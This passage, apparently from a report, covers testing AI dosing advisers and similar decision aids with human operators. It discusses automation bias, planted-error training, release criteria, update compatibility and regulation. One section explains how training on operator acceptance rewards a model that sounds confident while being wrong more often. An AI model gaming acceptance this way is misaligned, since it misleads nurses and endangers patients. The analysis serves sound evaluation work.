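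Westinghouse had given every discrepancy a tracking number and one of three priority levels. It planned a change for every discrepancy at the highest level, although it had not yet worked out what to change in the alarm system. It had also grouped the discrepancies by the part of the design they affected, to see which minor ones were part of a larger problem. The inspectors praised this analysis but noticed that Westinghouse had not entered the larger problems in the tracking system. A later NRC inspection of the unfinished work found no violations.

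Westinghouse left some lower-priority discrepancies uncorrected, reasoning that each had occurred only once and was not repeatable, had no significant consequences, proved on further analysis not to be real, or was a suggestion for improvement. The inspectors found these justifications reasonable. For an AI adviser, however, a single occurrence is a weak reason to dismiss a problem. If one of 30 nurses in a test accepts a dangerous dose, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. The developer should repeat the scenario with more nurses before dismissing the event.

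### Why fixing single failures is not enough

A hospital could fix every discrepancy on its list and still have an unsafe system. Morey and colleagues, who ran the nursing experiment at Ohio State, warn that patching alone does not make a system safer, because it removes only the weaknesses that people happened to find in testing and can introduce new ones. Morey told Ohio State University that because no algorithm is perfect, the people and the AI together must "be able to cope with a poor-performing AI algorithm".

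The NRC's nuclear guide also warns that when a plant makes many small modifications, its controls can become inconsistent, leaving operators unsure how each one works, and training on each change may be poor. A dosing adviser could develop similar problems if its developer added a separate pop-up for every missed error. Nurses would soon have a dozen warnings to dismiss, most of them irrelevant to the patient.

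Patches can also change how carefully operators check. Suppose the adviser gives 100 wrong doses a month and nurses catch 60 of them, so 40 get through. A patch then cuts the number of wrong doses to 50. If nurses still catch 60%, only 20 get through. But if the better adviser makes nurses less careful and they catch only 20%, the number that get through is still 40. The patch therefore helps only if nurses catch more than 20% of the remaining wrong doses, and finding that out requires another test with nurses.

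Ignoring a known error, such as the adviser overlooking kidney failure, would be hard to defend. The warning is more about which kind of fix to prefer. A special alert for kidney failure protects against one error, whereas a screen that always shows the patient data behind the dose might help nurses catch errors that nobody has thought of. Evaluators can check whether it does by retesting with errors that played no part in the redesign.

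### Changing the display and the procedure

One simple change to a procedure is to ask operators for their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. The Imperial College physicians worked this way and stopped most of the dangerous doses, although that experiment had no comparison group who saw the advice first. This step adds time to every decision, including the many in which the advice is right. A hospital could randomly assign nurses to the two procedures in the simulator and compare the reduction in over-reliance with the added time.

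Rewriting the instructions takes even less work. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) measured the effect when the language-learning company Duolingo rewrote them for the proctors of its online English test. An AI analyses the rhythm of each test taker's typing and flags those who may be copying a prepared text. A proctor then watches the recording and decides whether to accept the flag. Universities and visa authorities use the scores, so wrongly accepting a flag can seriously harm the test taker.

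The researchers attached fake flags to 170 sessions in which nobody had found misconduct, and mixed these sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling the proctors. The test takers already had their certified results, so the experiment could not affect them. Proctors rejected only 50% of the fake flags. ZenML's *Designing Human-AI Interaction for Critical Decision-Making in High-Stakes Testing* (2026), a summary of a Duolingo talk, adds that the same proctors consistently scored above 90% in checks of their accuracy in detecting real cheating. Those checks had evidently given little warning that proctors would fail to reject so many fake flags.

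Duolingo then changed the guidelines, which had listed irregular typing as one of the signs that could confirm a flag. The AI had raised the flag because of the typing, so a proctor who looked for this sign was partly repeating the AI's judgement instead of checking it. Duolingo removed irregular typing from the list, added the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors not to uphold a flag without suspicious behaviour on the video. A few months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 170 other sessions, and proctors rejected 71% of the fake flags.

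They also rejected more of the genuine flags, meaning those that the AI had really raised (13%, up from 9%). Nobody knows how many of these test takers had cheated, so some of the extra rejections may have been correct. Suppose, though, that all of them were mistakes, and that letting a cheat through is as bad as accusing an innocent person. If *f* is the share of flags that are false, the new guidelines reduce the total number of mistakes when

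21*f* > 4(1 − *f*), or *f* > 16%.

Belzak and colleagues estimate that the AI flags about 1% of test takers who are not copying. If two in 100 copied and the AI caught both, about a third of its flags would be false, and the change would be clearly worthwhile. If copying were much more common, the change might not be worthwhile.

The average also hid large differences between nationalities. Under the old guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of the fake flags on Western test takers but only 18% of those on Chinese test takers. Under the new guidelines, they rejected 87% and 71%. For Indian test takers, the rate rose from 40% to 58%, which was not statistically significant. These groups were small, with 15 to 30 people in each experiment.

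Belzak and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was not randomised and that other things may have changed between February and July. Duolingo could have found out whether the new guidelines caused the improvement by giving them to a random half of its proctors first. Even if they caused all of it, proctors still accepted 29% of the fake flags.

### Training the model on test results

A human-in-the-loop test, unlike a standalone test, gives the developer a list of the errors that operators fail to catch. Suppose a silent trial shows how often the real dosing adviser makes each of the two errors from the invented test with 30 nurses.

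| Error | Number per 100,000 recommendations | Share nurses miss | Number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose | 10 | 7% | 0.7 |
| Missing kidney warning | 200 | 53% | 107 |

The developer should work on the kidney warning first unless an overdose does about 160 times as much harm, even though the overdose looks more alarming. One scenario is far too little data to retrain a model, so the developer needs to find many similar patients in stored records, have experts label them, and check after retraining that the model has not become worse for other patients.

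#### When the model should stay silent

Sometimes the developer cannot correct an error but can predict where it will occur. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong about patients with kidney failure so often that operators did better without its advice on them. The AI should therefore give no advice on these patients until it improves.

This works only if nurses work out the dose themselves when the adviser gives no recommendation. They may instead assume that nothing is wrong, so the screen should state plainly that the adviser has no recommendation for this patient. The developer also has to measure the break-even rate again after the change, because nurses who receive advice only in easier cases may check it less.

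#### Learning from what operators accept

Operators sometimes accept wrong advice, so training a model on their acceptance rewards whatever makes them accept a recommendation, whether or not it is correct. This is a problem with using each accepted or rejected recommendation to score the model, even though these decisions seem to be an abundant source of training data.

Suppose one version of the adviser is right 90% of the time and gives plain explanations. Nurses accept 90% of its correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice, or 84% of all its recommendations. Another version is right only 85% of the time but sounds very confident. Nurses accept 98% of its correct advice and 90% of its wrong advice, or about 97% of all its recommendations. Training the model to maximise acceptance would push it towards the confident version, although nurses would then follow wrong advice in 13.5% of cases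 instead of 3%.

ZenML describes how this can become a vicious circle. The model makes a confident judgement, the reviewer approves it without much thought, and the approval goes into the records as truth. The model then becomes more confident, and reviewers defer to it more. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but Duolingo's figures suggest how bad the data could be. If proctors treated genuine false alarms as they treated the fake ones under the old guidelines, half would have gone into the training data as confirmed cheating.

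Asking operators more specific questions produces better data. ZenML gives the example of an AI that detects headphones during an exam. When proctors were asked only whether to flag a violation, a proctor who saw a hearing aid had to answer no, and the developer received data wrongly indicating that the AI had misread the image. Asking separately whether the object looks like headphones and whether it breaks the rules avoids this. Evaluators can likewise ask a nurse who rejects a dose whether it was unsafe or merely different from what the nurse preferred. They should also record how the nurse edits a dose, because the log may otherwise show an edited dose as accepted. Nurses can't report errors they didn't notice, so independent experts still need to review a sample of the accepted advice.

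Waiting to see what happens to the patient does not fully solve the problem either. Michigan Medicine's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research from Mount Sinai showing that retraining a model can make it worse. Suppose a model correctly warns that patients with certain signs are in danger, and doctors treat them early and save them. The new records will show that patients with those signs mostly survive, so a model trained on them may learn to associate the signs with survival and stop giving the warning.
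The records become more misleading as the original advice gets better. At a minimum, the developer needs to know which patients' doctors saw the model's advice and what they did differently because of it. Simulator scenarios avoid this problem because their writers decide the right answer beforehand, but there are too few scenarios to replace real records.

### Keeping practice and final scenarios apart

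Once developers have trained the model on a scenario, operators have practised it, or designers have revised a screen to deal with it, a good result on it may show only that the system and its operators can handle that case. The NRC therefore does not allow plants to train crews specifically for the validation scenarios, and it wants to exclude people who took part in earlier evaluations or pilot runs. The British air traffic control researchers similarly hid their final exercises from the AI developers until the test.

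A developer needs to test a fix both with the scenario that revealed the problem and with a new one. Repeating the kidney scenario shows whether the new screen solves the original problem. A new scenario, such as one in which the patient's liver is failing and the adviser again gives no warning, shows whether the improvement extends to other cases. Changing only the patient's name and age would not make the old scenario new.

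Information about the final scenarios can leak in less obvious ways. An evaluator may describe a failed scenario to the designers in enough detail that they build a fix around it. If the adviser is a language model run by an outside company, the company may keep the text of each session and later train on it. The evaluators should check whether it does before they use the final scenarios, and treat any scenario that may have reached the training data as practice material.

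A fresh set of scenarios does not help if the developer can keep taking the test until it passes. Suppose a mediocre system has a 20% chance of passing any one final test by luck. Over five attempts, each with new scenarios, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67%.

The test report should state how many final tests the developer has attempted and what changed between them. Writing several final test sets at the start also makes sense, because a team with only one will be tempted to reuse it after a failure, when time and money are short.

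### Training operators with planted errors

Planted errors can also help train operators. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students and an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. The automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During practice, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

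In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% and 18% failed to notice it in time. The students who had only heard the warning had evidently learned from their first missed alarm, but on a real ward a patient could die as a result of that first miss.

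The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not keep a closer watch while the aid was silent. A hospital should therefore let nurses practise with every important kind of error, especially bad advice and missing advice.

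In a larger study of wrong diagnoses by Reichenbach and colleagues, half of the 88 students met one at the beginning of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had seen only correct ones. With so few errors, the size of the benefit is uncertain. All the students had heard beforehand that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it.

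Warnings did little in these experiments, although cadets at West Point responded to a single description of how well tested their adviser was. The difference between the tasks may explain why. The cadets only had to decide how far to trust a recommendation, whereas the students had to keep looking up readings for half an hour to two hours, even though nearly everything the aid told them was right.

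*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students still made mistakes after practice. But a fall from 80% to 18% is worthwhile, even if it came from a small group of students.

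After practising on planted errors, nurses may start to reject good advice, much as Duolingo's proctors rejected more of the genuine flags. The practice cases should therefore include plenty of correct advice, and instructors should score unnecessary rejections as well as missed errors. Nurses also need to practise responding to an error once they notice it, such as by working out a safe dose without the adviser and telling colleagues who may be relying on it.

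### Qualification and refresher tests

The NRC wants crews to train before a validation test until their performance no longer changes much from one trial to the next. A hospital could apply the same standard before a nurse uses the adviser on patients. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted to their experiment only students who had passed a 45-minute test of finding faults without the aid. This may be one reason far fewer of them followed a wrong diagnosis than in the earlier experiment, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

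A short test can identify nurses who hardly check the advice, but it cannot show that a nurse is reliable. A nurse who misses one error in five has about an 11% chance (0.8<sup>10</sup>) of catching all ten planted errors. Some careless nurses will therefore get perfect scores, and a careful nurse may fail by bad luck. Results from the whole staff are more informative, because they can show that most nurses miss the same kind of error.

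How often nurses need a refresher is largely a guess. In the longer sessions run by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had experienced an early failure of the aid checked more thoroughly for the full two hours, opening 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid partly recovered, but their checking did not decline. This is encouraging, but two hours is less than a single shift, and the study did not test whether students would still check as thoroughly after the aid had worked perfectly for months.

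The NRC does not expect plants to repeat the full validation test at intervals, but it does expect them to monitor whether staff keep the skills that the validation relied on. A hospital could do the same, and find out how long its training lasts, by planting one error in a simulator session for some nurses one month after training, for others after three months and for others after six. It should test each nurse only once, because the test reminds them to check for errors. If the share of nurses who catch the error has fallen sharply at three months, the hospital should schedule refreshers before then.

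## Using the results to decide on release

Even after the developer has redesigned a dosing adviser and the hospital has trained its nurses, the adviser may not be good enough to use on patients. The decision on whether to release it often comes when the project is late and everyone involved wants to go ahead. That decision is easier to defend if the hospital settles how it will decide before the simulations begin.

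### Before the test

The hospital begins by naming the people who will decide whether to release the adviser. The developer should supply data and answer questions but have no vote, and the managers who chose the adviser shouldn't make the final decision either. A committee of nurses, doctors and pharmacists could decide, with one named person signing for the decision.

The committee then writes down the acceptance criteria, whether they come from engineering requirements, current practice, norms or expert judgement. It also writes down what will happen if the adviser fails to meet each one. Otherwise people tend to respond to a narrow failure by debating whether the criterion was too strict.

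The release criteria should include one for average performance and another that sets a minimum for each important group of scenarios. If the hospital checks only the average, good results on common, easy cases can outweigh terrible results on rare ones. The average is still needed because an adviser could meet every minimum and be no better than what the hospital has now.

The committee should choose a small number of groups before the test, because the worst of many groups will look bad by chance. If nurses' true accuracy is 90% in each of six groups, with 30 independent decisions per group, there is still about a 37% chance that at least one group will score 80% or less. Choosing groups after the test is worse, because someone could then hide a problem by merging a bad group with a good one.

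### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Release in stages | The adviser meets every criterion |
| Release for limited uses | It fails only in a group that the software can reliably recognise and exclude |
| Redesign | It fails elsewhere, but the cause is known and a fix is plausible |
| Rejection | It is worse than current practice overall, or nobody has a plausible fix |

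In a hypothetical test, 40 nurses use the adviser and 40 use the hospital's current dosing calculator. Each nurse treats one patient from each of four groups. The committee has set two criteria. First, the hospital must be 95% confident that the adviser's average share of safe doses, weighted by how common each group is on the ward, is no more than five percentage points below the calculator's. Second, in every group, at least 34 of the 40 nurses with the adviser (85%) must give a safe dose. With so few nurses, 34 safe doses show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 72%.

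| Group | Share of ward decisions | Safe doses with calculator | Safe doses with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable patient, right advice | 70% | 36 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Deteriorating patient, right advice | 15% | 32 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Complete record, wrong advice | 5% | 35 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Recent blood results missing, wrong advice | 10% | 33 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The weighted average is 91.0% with the adviser and 87.6% with the calculator. Given the margin of error, the adviser could still be about three points worse than the calculator, which is within the limit, so it passes the first criterion. A committee that looked only at the average would have released it, but it fails the second criterion because half the nurses gave an unsafe dose when blood results were missing.

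The adviser had treated missing blood results as normal. Software can easily check whether recent results exist, so the committee can choose a limited release in which the adviser gives no recommendation without them. If the failure had been in the third group, the committee would have to ask for a redesign instead, because the adviser cannot detect when its own advice is wrong.

Among the remaining patients, the adviser's advantage rises to 7.4 points. The hospital should not expect that much in practice, since removing the worst group after seeing the results always improves the average. It should also test the limit with nurses who have not seen these scenarios, in case they misinterpret a lack of advice. The software has to enforce the limit, because nurses may forget when not to use the adviser.

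### From silent trial to full use

The next step is a silent trial on the ward's own data. Suppose pharmacists review 2,000 hidden recommendations for patients with complete records and find that 5% are wrong. The true rate is then probably between 4% and 6%. The committee can recalculate the weighted average using this figure and the real frequency of each kind of patient, and see whether the adviser still passes. It must also check that the error rate is below the break-even rate, above which nurses would do better without the advice. If blood results turn out to be missing for 40% of patients instead of 10%, the adviser may give recommendations too rarely to be worth installing.

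The hospital can then release the adviser on one ward during day shifts, with a pharmacist checking each accepted dose before a patient receives it. If that goes well, the hospital can add night shifts and then other wards in random order, so that the wards still waiting provide a fair comparison. Each stage needs a minimum number of decisions as well as a minimum length, because a month without incidents is weak evidence if nurses hardly used the adviser.

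The committee should set the conditions for withdrawal before release, while nobody depends on the adviser. A single overdose that the adviser recommended might be enough to suspend it until staff know the cause. To catch slower changes, pharmacists could review 200 recommendations a month and suspend the adviser if they find 18 or more wrong ones. At the expected error rate of 5%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about one month in 80. If the error rate doubled, pharmacists would have about a 70% chance of detecting the change each month, so they would probably detect it within two months. The hospital also needs to track how often nurses accept wrong doses.

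Any senior nurse on duty should be able to switch the adviser off, but only the committee should be able to switch it back on. This works only if the old calculator is still available and nurses remember how to use it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends similar precautions for military decision support. Commanders would decide when, where and in what context a unit may use a system, and operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass examinations. Units would renew their certification regularly, and a designated officer would record the system's flaws and users' mistakes.

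### Why a more accurate update can do harm

All of this evidence concerns one version of the adviser. The developer may release another in three months, before a full test of the current version would be finished.

Skipping the test is risky even if the new version is more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed why in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI judged whether objects were defective. A player could accept the AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose a guaranteed correct answer, which neither earned nor lost money. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. Players could profit only by learning where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

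Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update introduced no new errors. For example, an AI that used to fail on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better than they would have with the old version. For other players, the updated AI failed on objects it used to judge correctly, and they did worse than they would have without the update.

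In the game, this effect can be large. A player who knows exactly where the old version fails accepts 80 answers in 100 and earns 320 cents. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors fall among those 80, and the same player earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, although the new version makes fewer mistakes than the old version.

The researchers designed the game so that nobody could judge the objects by looking at them. A nurse can sometimes see that a dose is wrong without knowing anything about the AI, so the harm on a ward might be smaller. It might also last longer, because many mistakes would take days to come to light. Players learned after every round whether the AI had been right, and their performance recovered as they discovered the new pattern. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that this period of relearning could itself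 be dangerous. Nurses would be learning from mistakes made on patients.

Developers can estimate the risk without any operators. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

*C* = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

In the worst case above, *C* is 65/80, or 81%. The researchers also trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the earlier model and 5,000 for the later one. The later models all performed better, but *C* ranged from only 40% to 76%. Few commercial updates involve 25 times as much data, so *C* would probably be higher for most of them.

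An update with a high compatibility score can still increase the number of errors that operators miss. Suppose the old dosing adviser is right in 900 of 1,000 stored cases and the new one in 920, with a compatibility score of 95%. The new version then gets 45 cases wrong that the old one got right, and repeats 35 of the old errors. If nurses catch 60% of the familiar errors but only 20% of the new ones, they miss 50 errors, compared with 40 before the update.

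Bansal and colleagues reduced this problem by training the new version with an added penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. Developers could usually gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but beyond a certain point, further gains required giving up more accuracy.

Explaining the update to users would help too, but this is hard. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two patients a month apart and get different diagnoses, with no guarantee that the later one is better. If each hospital retrains the system on its own patients, a doctor who works at two of them may get different answers on the same day, and a test at one hospital would not cover the other's version.

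### Which updates need operators again

A hospital can sort updates by what has changed.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| A repair that leaves every output on stored cases the same | Stored cases only |
| A retrained model with few new errors, all of familiar kinds | Stored cases, then a small fixed set of scenarios with operators |
| New kinds of error, or new errors in a dangerous group | New scenarios with operators, built around those errors |
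| A new screen, alert threshold or style of explanation | Operators again, in every scenario the change affects |
| A different language model, new users or new kinds of patient | Full test |

A small, fixed set of scenarios makes testing frequent updates manageable. It might contain eight scenarios that a nurse can finish in two hours, including ones from the groups in which nurses did worst. Evaluators compare the results with those for the version already in use.

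Such a screen can detect a large drop in performance but will usually miss a modest one. Suppose 85% of nurses catch a certain error with the present version, and the hospital blocks an update if fewer than 14 of 20 nurses catch it. If the update doesn't change the true rate, the screen will wrongly block it about 2% of the time. The screen will block the update 94% of the time if the true rate has fallen to 50%, but only 21% of the time if it has fallen to 75%.

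Small losses can also add up. If each update lowers performance by two points and the hospital accepts a drop of up to three per update, six updates in a row can pass while performance falls by 12 points. The hospital should therefore compare each version with the one that passed the full test as well as with its immediate predecessor, and repeat the full test at fixed intervals.

Like a final test, each screen needs nurses who have not seen the scenarios, and the developer should learn only whether the update passed. An urgent security repair can be released after it is tested on the stored cases, as long as pharmacists check more doses until nurses have completed the screen.

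### What authorities require in late 2026

American medical and nuclear regulators come closest to asking for the kind of test described here. European AI law focuses more on whether people can oversee a system, and the main American policy on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support.

#### American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects medical device makers to study how people use their devices. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, the FDA's main guidance on the subject, updated in 2026, still calls for validation tests with representative users from each distinct group. A device for nurses and patients would need tests with both groups.

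Some decision-support software is not legally a device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions it must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous glucose reading.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
- It supports a health professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it.
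- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

FDA does not consider the last condition met when a decision is critical and urgent, because automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information. Software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is therefore regulated as a device, while software that estimates a patient's long-term risk may not be. Software that recommends vasopressor doses in intensive care would almost certainly still be regulated as a device.

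The weak point is that people who can review a recommendation may not actually do so. The Imperial College physicians could see four explanations but did not clearly look at them more when the advice was dangerous. FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to determine whether their software meets the condition. A company can therefore place a product outside the device rules without watching anyone use it.

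For software that is a medical device, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) sets out three categories that determine what a company should send to the agency. FDA began to apply it on 1 August 2026. A change that does not affect users needs only a conclusion and a short summary. A product with no critical tasks, or with a simple and familiar interface, needs an explanation of why the company is sending no validation data. For all other products, FDA wants a full report with a validation test. One example is an implanted drug pump whose monochrome programmer is replaced by a touchscreen with new menus.

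FDA's example of the lightest category is an improved algorithm for software that detects lesions in the gut, with no change to the screen. This is hard to reconcile with Bansal and colleagues' findings, since new errors can mislead a doctor even when the screen stays the same. FDA officials stressed that the categories determine what a company submits and do not change what it should test. A careful company would still test such an update with doctors, but FDA might never see the results.

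Many updates to AI devices would normally need a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes how a company can get a set of planned changes approved in advance. In the 2024 version, the company lists the changes, the tests and the acceptance criteria, and assesses the risks. It compares each new version with both the original and the latest one, which guards against small losses adding up over several updates. If an update misses its criteria and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company must record this and leave the update out. The plan should also cover how users will learn about changes, any new training they need and, where appropriate, monitoring after release. FDA spells out a comparison only between AI models, so a company that wants to know how an update affects nurses has to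 add its own tests with nurses.

#### Europe

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Companies must test high-risk systems before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not explicitly require companies to show in a test that operators catch the system's errors, although doing so would be good evidence that oversight is effective.

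Under the original timetable, these duties were to start in August 2026 for listed uses, including the sorting of emergency calls, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the Act's current text before planning around these dates.

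The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published proposals on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works with them as a team, and they address human factors as well as software reliability. The proposals would cover a system that advises air traffic controllers, but they are not binding.

#### American nuclear plants

The NRC finalised Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for commercial reactors, in 2026. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires a plant's design to reflect "state-of-the-art" human factors engineering wherever people's work supports safety. Displays must directly indicate whether relief valves are open or closed, which the operators at Three Mile Island needed to know.

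This part of the rules does not itself mention a simulator test. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) includes validation among 12 human factors activities. Reviewers can draw on these to build a plan for each plant, concentrating on safety tasks that people may find difficult. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into two classes, those whose safety depends on what operators do in an emergency and those that can deal with an emergency by themselves. Morrow and Hughes Green write that the class strongly affects how much human factors work an applicant must do. An AI adviser for emergencies would therefore deserve much closer study in a plant that depends on its operators.

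#### American military systems

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to the assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person still authorises the attack. In their view, the software has already narrowed the choices before that person decides.

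They want the directive to make a specific person accountable for each attack that involves such AI, and to require operators to review every target the AI suggests. They also call for more testing, including in realistic simulated "military ranges". The testing matters more than the duty to review, because ordering people to check carefully does not make them able to do it under pressure. The Air Force's experiments in Las Vegas show that the gap in the directive has not prevented testing, but because of that gap, the directive gives a commander no assurance that anyone has tested a particular system with its operators.

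### The case against mandatory testing

Requiring companies to test every decision-support system with operators would have serious drawbacks. The hypothetical test above takes 80 nurses away from patients for perhaps half a day each, and a small company may be unable to pay for it. While a slow test runs, people also keep using an old version with known faults. Companies might redesign products to fit an exemption, or remove the human operator if the rules applied only to systems that advise one.

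Delaying release can also lead to deaths. Suppose an adviser would prevent five serious dosing errors a month, and a test delays its release by six months. The delay allows 30 errors that the adviser would have prevented. Suppose also that an undetected flaw would cause 200 serious errors before anyone noticed, and that the test would certainly find it. If the chance of such a flaw is 10%, the test prevents 20 errors on average, fewer than the delay allows. The test is worthwhile only if the chance is above 15%.

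Critics can add that hospitals rarely test their existing methods this way. In the invented results, the old calculator would have fallen short of the minimum of 34 nurses in two of the four groups. If a hospital rejected a new adviser for scoring 33 in a group where the calculator scored 32, its patients would miss out on an improvement.

These are good arguments against requiring the same heavy test for every system, but weaker ones against testing in proportion to the possible harm. In the example, if the hospital runs the silent trial and the simulation at the same time and shortens the delay to two months, the test becomes worthwhile when the chance of a serious flaw is above 5%. Where current practice is poor, the minimum can be set relative to it. The NRC adopted its scalable reviews partly because guidance written for large reactors could require more than the lower risks of smaller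 ones justify. The lighter test at Duke Energy's plants still found problems that managers considered relevant.

Monitoring after release may be enough for software that suggests the order of routine appointments. If a later check would catch most bad advice before it did harm, a test with a dozen operators and a few scenarios might be enough. The full procedure is reasonable if accepting one bad recommendation could kill a patient within the hour.

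Someone has to judge the possible harm before the test, and a developer who wants a lighter test has a reason to underestimate it. A developer might rate bad dosing advice as low-risk because nurses will catch it, but the test is meant to measure whether they do. Boeing made the same mistake when it assumed pilots would correct MCAS errors. The level of testing should therefore depend on what would happen if the operator followed the bad advice.
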